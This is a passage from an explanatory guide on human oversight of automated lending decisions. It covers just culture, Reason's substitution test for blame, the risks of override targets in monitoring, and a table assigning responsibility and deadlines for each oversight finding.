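The lender can judge individuals fairly only after this analysis, because it then knows what they could see and do. However, if it suspects before then that an assessor has been refusing people because of their nationality, it should take that person off cases immediately, as a precaution rather than a punishment. If the suspicion proves correct, all the assessor's recent decisions are in doubt. The ICO expects organisations to have a process for reviewing decisions again in case of "one rogue human reviewer". At 22 files a day, three months of work is about 1,320 files, which would take 352 hours to repeat.

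### Just culture and the substitution test

In a 1997 book on organisational accidents, the British psychologist James Reason described what he called a just culture, in which staff can report honest mistakes without fearing punishment but also know which conduct the organisation will not accept. His argument for it was mainly practical. An organisation learns about most near misses only if the people involved report them, and few will do so if they may lose their jobs as a result.

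To decide whether a person should be blamed for an act, Reason first asked whether they meant to cause harm, were under the influence of drink or drugs, or knowingly broke a workable rule. He then used a substitution test taken from the aviation researcher Neil Johnston. The test is to imagine a colleague with similar training and experience in the same situation, with only the information available at the time. If the colleague would probably have done the same, blaming the individual is inappropriate, and replacing them would not prevent a repetition.

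The lender can test whether other assessors would have caught the error. It can put an anonymised copy of the file into the queues of eight colleagues who do not know about the error, at the same time of day and with the same daily workload. If six of them also confirm the refusal, the first assessor did what most of their colleagues would have done. This is fairer than telling colleagues about the error and asking whether they would have caught it, because nearly everyone finds an error obvious once somebody has pointed it out.

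### Does this let everyone off?

Critics object that such a test excuses whatever is common. If all 15 assessors confirm refusals without opening the payslips, each can say that the other 14 would have done the same. Their manager can say that any manager with such a long queue would have tolerated it. An applicant can then be wrongly refused without anyone being at fault under the test.

The order of Reason's questions gives part of the answer. If an assessor had 16 minutes and knew that the rules required opening the payslip but chose not to, the assessor knowingly broke a workable rule, so colleagues' habits are no excuse. If the assessor had four minutes, the rule was not workable, and whoever set the caseload has to explain why.

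The test also applies to designers and managers, and they will sometimes fail it. Suppose a trial showed that a review takes 15 minutes, and an operations manager still allowed only 12. The lender can ask whether another competent operations manager who had seen the trial would have done that without warning the owner. If not, the manager should expect consequences. The comparison should be with a competent member of the profession, not with the manager's own colleagues. Otherwise the department head's silence about Robodebt would be excusable just because other officials might have kept quiet too.

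A person who passes the test is not punished but still has to explain what happened. The accountable owner has to answer to the board for a bad habit that 15 people share, even if none of the 15 deserves a warning. The applicant gets a new decision, an explanation and any compensation due, whatever the lender concludes about its staff.

The objection still has some force, because someone has to decide what counts as a competent colleague or a workable rule. Managers may understand their own difficulties better than those of their assessors, and so judge themselves more leniently. The lender can reduce this risk by having the independent checker apply the test to managers and designers.

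### When monitoring makes things worse

Monitoring can make assessors afraid to override the model, so the lender should tell them what it records about them, who sees the figures and what consequences the figures can have. It could give the designers and the owner only team figures, and let each assessor see their own results before their manager does. Figures about an assessor are personal data too, and in the Netherlands an employer generally needs the works council's consent for a system that monitors staff performance.

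Targets for overrides are particularly risky. The EDPS suggests performance indicators for oversight such as the error detection rate, which makes a sensible goal, and the override frequency, which does not. If the lender rewarded assessors for overriding 5% of refusals, they could meet the target by picking files at random, which would save fewer than one of the 15 people a day. If it rewarded a low override rate, they could meet the target by checking nothing.

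Monitoring numbers can also look worse while the process is improving. After the lender introduces a just culture, it should expect reports of mistakes to rise for a while. If its board reacts by demanding names, staff will soon report fewer mistakes without making fewer of them.

### Who acts on each result

A measurement helps applicants only if somebody has to act on it, so the table assigns each result to one person, following the lender's responsibility chart. The GDPR normally gives a controller one month to answer someone who contests an automated decision. The lender has to set the other deadlines itself, and those in the table are suggestions.

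| Result | Who acts | What they do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision about a real person | Assessors' manager | Has the case decided again | Next working day |
| Same fault in several files | Named assessor on shift | Decides whether to stop the model | One hour |
| Fewer than 20 of 40 seeded errors caught | Lead designer | Finds the cause and proposes a remedy | One week |
| Queue needs more hours than assessors have | Owner | Hires, slows down or refuses fewer people | Two weeks, with excess files on hold |
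| Misses cluster in one assessor | Assessors' manager | Repeats the test and talks to the assessor | One week, before any discipline |
| Sharp fall in overrides | Independent checker | Audits confirmed refusals | Two weeks |
| Applicant refused despite an override | Lead designer | Repairs the process and finds similar cases | Two working days |

If a deadline passes without action, the independent checker should tell the board and the owner at the same time. The owner may have a good reason to wait, such as needing to trial a new screen first, but should then write down the reason, a new deadline and what will protect applicants until then.

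Findings can also stall when the people in charge change. Borraz (2026) reports in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that Spain's Interior Ministry is preparing a new VioGén protocol after studying dozens of killings and attempted killings. But the ministry is serving only in a caretaker role, and the next government will have to put the protocol into effect. When the lender's head of lending changes jobs, the successor should sign for the list of unresolved findings on the first day, and the original deadlines should still apply.
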